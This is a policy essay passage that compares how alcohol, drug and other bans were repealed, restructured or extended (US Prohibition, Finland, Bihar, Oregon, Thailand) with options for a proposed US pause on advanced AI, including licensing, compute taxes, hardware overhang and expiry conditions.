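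Repeal campaigners distrusted state legislatures, where rural areas had more than their share of seats. They calculated that as few as 132 state senators, spread over 13 states, could defeat repeal. Congress therefore sent the new amendment to specially elected state conventions, the only time it has done so. No law explained how to hold one, but a group of lawyers had drafted a model bill and sent it to every governor. In most states, voters chose between delegates pledged to support repeal and delegates pledged to oppose it, so each election worked like a referendum. Nearly 21 million people voted in 37 states, and 72.9 per cent of them chose repeal. Only North and South Carolina voted against it. On 5 December 1933, less than ten months after Congress had acted, Utah became the 36th state to ratify.

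The campaigners also refused to compromise. One Senate draft would have let Congress go on banning saloons, and the association's president said he would rather keep the Eighteenth Amendment than accept that draft. The Senate removed the saloon clause by a single vote.

S. 5493 would be an ordinary law, so a later Congress could amend or repeal it without the states' approval. That would make mistakes easier to correct. But it would also make it easier for AI companies to get the ban weakened or repealed, because they would need to persuade only Congress and the president, and they have far more money than the groups that campaigned to repeal Prohibition had.

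### Local choice

The Twenty-first Amendment let each state write its own liquor laws and banned bringing alcohol into a state in violation of them. By 1936, Kyvig reports, 25 states licensed private sellers, 15 sold spirits through government shops, and eight still banned liquor sales. Most states tried to keep the old saloon from returning, for example by requiring bars to serve food. Almost all of them stopped brewers and distillers from owning bars, because such owners had pushed barkeepers to sell as much as they could. Between 1936 and 1941, Americans drank about 60 per cent as much alcohol per person as in 1915, although infant deaths had risen where sales resumed.

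About half the states let counties or towns decide their own alcohol policy, according to *Policy Decentralization in the Post-Prohibition Era* (Arnold and Sieg, 2023). They studied Texas, using votes in the legislature and 302 county referendums between 1937 and 1952 to estimate what different voters wanted. Most of the referendums offered a choice between staying dry and allowing only beer and wine. Arnold and Sieg estimate that the best single statewide policy would have made voters 43 per cent better off than staying dry, and the best local policies up to 79 per cent better off.

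Arnold and Sieg also found that voters cared little about the liquor laws of neighbouring counties, even though Jacks and colleagues found that infant deaths also rose in dry counties next to wet ones. Voters in the 1930s did not know that drinking during pregnancy could harm a baby, so their votes could not reflect that harm.

Local choice works best when the harm stays local. A town can reasonably decide whether to accept a data centre's noise and water use. But if one state allowed companies to build superintelligence, people in every other state would share the risk.

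### Finland and Bihar

Finland banned alcohol in June 1919, and smugglers soon brought in large quantities of spirits by sea. The Depression then made the lost taxes harder to ignore, as it did in the United States. In an advisory referendum in December 1931, about 70 per cent of voters chose to end the ban, 28 per cent chose to keep it, and fewer than 2 per cent chose to allow only weaker drinks. The government opened state liquor shops in April 1932, and their successor, Alko, still has a monopoly on retail sales of spirits.

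The Indian state of Bihar, with about 130 million people, has kept the ban it introduced in April 2016 on making, transporting, selling and drinking alcohol. Unlike the Volstead Act, Bihar's law also punishes drinkers. *Effects of a large-scale alcohol ban on population-level alcohol intake* (Chakrabarti, Christopher and colleagues, 2024) compared changes in Bihar with changes in neighbouring states. It found that the ban reduced the share of men who drank daily or weekly by 7.1 percentage points. The share of women who reported sexual violence by a partner fell by 5.5 points, and the share who reported emotional violence fell by 4.8 points.

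The drinking figures come from surveys, and after 2016 men who reported drinking were admitting to a crime, so drinking may have fallen less than the figures suggest. The women's answers are less prone to this problem. Evidence from the Indian state of Kerala also suggests that restricting alcohol can reduce violence. Kerala closed most of its bars in 2014 and let them reopen in 2017. Basu, Byambasuren and Chau (2025), in *Alcohol Consumption and Intimate Partner Violence*, found that drinking in bars and partner violence both fell during the ban, then returned to their earlier levels.

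Sahay, Gautam and colleagues (2026) judge Bihar's ban a failure and call for its repeal in *Macro Perspective of Bihar's Development*, a draft paper on the state's economy for an August 2026 conference. The Wire reports that they blame the ban for lost revenue, more illegal trade and wider use of other drugs. They also note that police recorded more crimes against women after the ban, but concede that better reporting may explain part of the increase. Chakrabarti and colleagues' surveys are better evidence on domestic violence, because many victims never go to the police.

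The size of the lost revenue is also disputed. According to the paper, alcohol taxes provided about 14 per cent of Bihar's revenue before the ban, but a politician from the party that introduced it told The Free Press Journal that the figure was just over 3 per cent. The two figures may be shares of different totals, because Bihar gets most of its money from the central government. If the state raised a quarter of its revenue itself, 14 per cent of that quarter would be 3.5 per cent of the total.

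No major party in Bihar seems ready to end the ban. In September 2026 the chief minister, Samrat Chaudhary, put the lost revenue at about 200 billion rupees but said the ban had been introduced in support of women and would continue, according to Webindia123's *Nitish Kumar made a historic decision, liquor prohibition will continue in Bihar* (2026). The Pioneer's *JD(U) rules out review of Bihar's liquor prohibition law amid Manjhi's remarks* (2026) reports that an opposition politician who complained that some officials had grown rich from illegal sales still wanted stricter enforcement rather than repeal. Lost revenue can therefore strengthen the case for repeal but not be enough to bring it about.

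### Why most drug bans have lasted

Some bans may survive because few people use the product and society has never fully accepted it. Alcohol in the United States met neither condition. Bihar's ban meets the first, since fewer than a third of men and hardly any women there drank before 2016.

The pattern among drugs is similar. In 2023, about 22 per cent of Americans aged 12 or over used cannabis, about 2 per cent used cocaine and fewer than 0.5 per cent used heroin. About half the states now let adults buy cannabis for pleasure, while heroin and cocaine remain illegal nationwide. Long acceptance also seems to matter. Bolivia left the main UN drug treaty in 2012 and rejoined a year later with an exemption for chewing coca leaf, an ancient custom in the Andes. But cannabis was not widely accepted in the United States when the government banned it in 1937. Millions of Americans began using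 it in the 1960s and 1970s despite the ban, so both use and acceptance can grow while a product is illegal.

*Legalization, Decriminalization, and Other Alternatives to Prohibitions That Create Illegal Markets* (Caulkins, 2025) compares bans on many goods and services. Some bans have ended even though few people broke them. Several American states, starting with Oregon in 1994, have legalised assisted suicide, although there was almost no illegal market for it. Other bans last because a legal substitute is good enough. The United States bans walk-behind mowers without a switch that stops the blade when the user lets go, and gangs do not sell the banned mowers.

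In November 2020, Oregon voters replaced criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of any drug with a $100 fine, which people could avoid by calling a health line. Arrests fell sharply, but overdose deaths and complaints about public drug use rose. Caulkins thinks the deaths probably rose because fentanyl reached Oregon at about the same time. In a 2024 study, Michael Zoorob and colleagues found no link between the new law and fatal overdoses after adjusting for the spread of fentanyl. The legislature made possession a crime again starting in September 2024.

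Thailand removed cannabis from its list of narcotics in June 2022, before parliament had passed a law to regulate sales, and thousands of shops opened. In June 2025 the government limited sales of cannabis flower to people with a prescription. Oregon and Thailand both restored some restrictions within a few years, before people had grown used to the new freedom. In both places, visible changes in the streets gave opponents a strong argument, regardless of how the looser laws affected health.

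On this account, a ban on superintelligence would have a better chance of lasting than a ban on chatbots that people already use, because nobody has superintelligence yet and less capable AI could serve as a legal substitute. But AI can spread much faster than cannabis did, so a banned model that became popular through a leak or a foreign service could gain in months the kind of acceptance that took cannabis decades.

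### Between a ban and a free market

A government that ends a ban still has to decide who may supply the product and on what terms. Caulkins argues that "legalisation" covers so many different policies that treating it as a single choice is misleading. The table shows what the main options could look like for AI.

| Option | Example | AI version | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Private liquor shops | Approved companies may train advanced models if they meet safety and security rules | Companies lobby for looser rules |
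| State monopoly | Alko in Finland | One public or international laboratory trains all advanced models | Governments may want powerful AI for themselves |
| Taxation | Taxes on alcohol and cigarettes | A tax on the compute used in training | Rich developers can afford it |
| Decriminalisation | Oregon, 2021–24 | People may use banned models, but nobody may train or distribute them | Illegal suppliers stay in business |
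| Penalties for buyers only | Sweden's law on paid sex | Companies that buy services from a banned model face fines | Developers can still use the model themselves |

Licensing is closest to what S. 5493 proposes after its pause, when companies would need a charter to build advanced AI. Licences can also limit the product, as Vermont's cap on THC does, so a licence for AI might limit training compute or forbid certain abilities. Caulkins warns that legalisation in the United States tends to pass with lower taxes and fewer rules than public-health experts would prefer. AI companies would probably press for similar concessions.

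A state monopoly on alcohol sales removes the private seller's incentive to promote heavy drinking. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy and two colleagues proposed a similar monopoly for AI, in which only an international consortium would be allowed to develop the most advanced systems. But a government could gain military power from a stronger AI model, while it gains little from selling stronger whiskey. A monopoly would stop companies from racing each other, but it might not make the remaining developer cautious.

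Taxes are poorly suited to preventing a single catastrophe. A training run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours on H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed, which costs $14 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. A 100 per cent tax would raise that to $28 million, which a large company could easily pay. Taxes work better for alcohol, where a partial reduction still brings part of the benefit. A tax on training could still pay for inspections and slow less wealthy developers.

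Caulkins disputes the common view that decriminalisation is halfway to legalisation. Removing penalties for users may cut arrests by more than half, but illegal dealers still supply the whole market, and they may sell more if users no longer fear arrest. An AI law could similarly prosecute people who train or publish a banned model but not those who download it. This would avoid searches of private homes, but it would do nothing about copies already in circulation.

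Sweden's law on paid sex, in force since 1999, punishes buyers but not sellers. Punishing buyers of AI services might help against a foreign developer outside a government's reach, because its business customers in the country would be much easier to identify and fine. It would not stop the developer from using the model for its own purposes.

Before governments impose or lift a ban, Caulkins would like them to study how an illegal market might respond, much as they already study the environmental effects of large projects. He admits that this could delay urgent action and that Congress seldom binds itself to such rules. For AI, the study would also have to consider what a developer might build in secret and never sell.

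### A lapse that no one can reverse

Oregon could make drug possession a crime again because people use up their drugs and have to buy more. The United States could likewise have banned alcohol again after 1933, since the bottles people kept would eventually have run out. If a company published a dangerous model during a lapse in an AI ban, a new ban could stop further training but could not recall the copies.

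Even a short lapse could therefore have a permanent effect. If there is a 2 per cent chance each month that someone trains and releases such a model while the ban is not in force, the chance over a six-month gap is 1 − 0.98^6, or about 11 per cent. A six-month gap in a drug ban might do serious harm by creating some new addicts, but the supply would still shrink when the ban returned.

Keeping a ban too long can also cause permanent losses. If advanced AI would have led to a cure for a disease, ending the ban later would not help people who had already died of it.

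### Chips that pile up during a pause

Some critics of a pause fear "hardware overhang", the unused potential that would build up if chips kept improving while companies could not train larger models. After a five-year pause, companies could use all the new hardware at once. AI might then advance in months by as much as it would otherwise have advanced in years, leaving researchers and governments little time to adapt.

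The size of the jump would depend on how many chips companies kept buying. If the compute available for a single training run kept growing about fivefold a year, as it has since 2020, the first run after a five-year pause could use 3,125 (5^5) times as much compute as the last one before it. But most of this growth has come from spending more on chips. If budgets stayed the same and each dollar bought 1.4 times as much compute as the year before, the first run would be only about 5.4 times as large.

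AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* examined several hundred graphs of technological progress to find out how common such jumps are. It found no clear example of steady progress that was halted by an outside cause, such as a war or a law, and then rapidly returned to the old trend as better components became available.

The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, and engineers developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and speeds rose rapidly for two years, but they did not quite return to the old trend before progress paused again. Optical cables fully caught up after a pause, but that pause had a technical cause. The next generation needed three separate improvements to work together, so it arrived late and brought a larger gain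 than usual.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhang is rare. Governments seldom lift restrictions completely. Investors and skilled workers leave a field when its future looks doubtful, and the workers may be slow to return. A ban can also slow progress in the components themselves if the banned technology accounts for much of the demand for them. AI accounts for most of the demand for AI chips, so a ban on AI would probably slow the development of better chips. Record-breaking cars, by contrast, made up almost none of the demand for jet engines, so their absence did not hold engines back.

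The last of these reasons applies less to a ban that covers only training. Companies would still need chips to run existing models for their customers, so the stock of chips might keep growing, and many chips that run models can also train them. This is one reason for the limits on chip production that Scher and colleagues propose.

The search is also weaker evidence than the number of graphs suggests, because very few of those technologies went through a pause that was imposed from outside and then fully lifted. If there were only five such cases, and each had a 30 per cent chance of rapid catch-up, a search would find at most one example about 53 per cent of the time. So finding only one partial case in several hundred graphs does not rule out a fairly high risk of overhang.

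American television may be a counterexample. The US government stopped approving new stations in September 1948 while it sorted out interference problems. When it lifted the freeze in April 1952, the country had 108 stations. By the start of 1954 it had about 350. Sets, programmes and would-be broadcasters had multiplied during the wait. The parallel with AI is loose, because the jump was in the number of stations rather than in what the technology could do. But AI developers might also be able to expand quickly after a pause, by using methods they already know on many more chips.

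Prohibition is a poor test of whether production costs drop suddenly when a ban ends. AI Impacts found no good figures for the cost of making alcohol before and after the ban. It notes that drinking was low after repeal, which doesn't suggest a sudden drop in cost, but the Depression could also explain this.

Overhang is therefore plausible for AI but not the most likely result. A government could reduce the danger by raising a compute limit in steps. If the limit doubled every six months, it would take almost three years to rise from 10^25 operations to the 5 × 10^26 used for Grok 4. Regulators could test the models at each step and stop if they found a problem, but only if inspectors could still enforce the lower limit.

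### Expiry dates and conditions

A temporary ban can lapse or become permanent. In 1994 Congress banned the sale of certain semi-automatic rifles for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. In February 2018, the Drug Enforcement Administration banned all chemical relatives of fentanyl for two years. Congress extended that ban several times and made it permanent in July 2025. AI Impacts argues that temporary bans are usually extended, because the groups that won the ban still exist when it is due to end, while the industry that opposed it may have lost money and influence.

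That argument may not hold for AI companies. If a law let them keep selling access to existing models, they would still have plenty of money for lobbying when the expiry date approached. They would also only need to prevent a vote, which is usually easier than winning one. An automatic expiry date is therefore particularly dangerous for a technology that no one could recall, because a deadlocked Congress could end the ban by accident.

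The alternative is to keep a ban until someone meets a stated condition. The pause in S. 5493 ends when an AI department is fully staffed and has clear rules. That is fairly easy to check, but it doesn't show that AI is safe. A president who disliked the pause could hire staff quickly and issue weak rules, while one who wanted it to last could leave a few posts empty.

A condition about safety would be closer to the ban's purpose but harder to judge. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and strong public support. It did not specify how many scientists would have to agree or who would count them. A law would need to name a body to decide and the evidence it should consider. It could also require Congress to approve the decision, so that neither a missed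 deadline nor a single official could end the ban.

Biologists have lifted a ban in stages before. In 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called for a temporary halt to experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. After the Asilomar conference in 1975, strict rules replaced the halt, with tighter precautions for riskier work. Regulators relaxed many of the rules as the experiments proved safer than people had feared. Biologists could begin with weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. AI developers can similarly begin with small models, but a small model may behave safely only because it lacks the abilities that would make a larger one dangerous.
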